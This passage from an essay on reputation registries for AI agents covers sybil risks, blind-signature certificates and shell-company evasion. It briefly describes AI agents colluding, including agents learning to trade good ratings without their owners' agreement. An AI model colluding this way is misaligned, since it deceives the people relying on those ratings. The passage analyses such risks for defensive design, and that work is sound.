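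Separate ownership is the hardest condition to verify, and agents can now operate in large numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during a single evaluation. Zhu and colleagues tested only two colluders among nine agents, but a party with 1,200 could outnumber the honest members of many groups.

Even agents with separate owners can collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways groups of AI agents can fail, and includes pricing algorithms at German petrol stations among its examples of collusion. Agents that rate one another could likewise learn to exchange good ratings without their owners agreeing to it.

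The table applies the four conditions to some typical cases.

| Agents | Lasting identity | Stake in the future | Independent observations | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers for established firms, using different models | Yes | Through the firms | Mostly | Yes |
| The same buyers, all using one model | Yes | Through the firm | In part | Yes |
| Many agents run by one operator | If the operator keeps their names | Through the operator | In part | No |
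| Anonymous agents on an open network | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Purchasing agents for established firms come closest to the buyers and sellers in the models. If these agents all run on the same AI model, the group can still punish their owners for lying, but it should give less weight to agreement among the agents. Reports from anonymous agents deserve little weight unless they contain evidence that others can check.

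### Registering agents

Recent proposals for AI agents include public registries that give each agent an identifier and collect ratings of its conduct. An agent can sign its reports with a secret key so that nobody else can write under its name, but an operator can create a million keys as easily as one. Douceur notes that most research on electronic identity had dealt with whether a name lasts and whether others can forge it, rather than whether two names belong to different parties.

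Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to limit the number of names without revealing who owns them. An authority that knows who everyone is gives each person one certificate for each community. Members cooperate only with names that have a certificate, so everybody has a reason to use theirs, and a cheater can't get another. Newcomers don't have to pay dues, and the poor aren't excluded.

The applicant uses a blind signature to keep the authority from learning which name it has certified. This is like putting a letter with the new name into an envelope lined with carbon paper. The authority checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant then removes the letter and shows it to the community. She should wait a while before showing it, because if the name appeared immediately after her application, the authority could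 tell it was hers.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner. Limiting each owner to one agent would be impractical, since a firm may have good reasons to run 1,000. The registry could give all of a firm's agents a common mark. Members could then rate each agent separately, but count the firm as one witness when its agents agree. The mark need not reveal the firm's name, although frequent use would make the name easier to guess.

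An owner could still evade the limit by setting up companies that look unrelated. If each company costs $500 to form, the owner effectively pays $500 for each extra witness. That would be enough to protect ratings of pizza deliveries, but not a $7 million bet.

The operators of a registry may also rely on somebody else's checks without realizing it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. This limited the number of identities only as long as addresses were hard to get, and a proposed change to the internet's address system would have removed that limit. A registry of AI agents that relies on phone numbers or cloud accounts could lose its limit in the same way if providers handed them out more freely.

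The registry's operator can expel anyone by cancelling their certificate, which gives it the same opportunity for extortion as the law merchant who kept the traders' records. Competing registries would weaken this threat, but an owner could then collect a certificate from each one unless the registries compared their lists of owners. If they did, a leak at any one registry could expose the owners registered with all the others.
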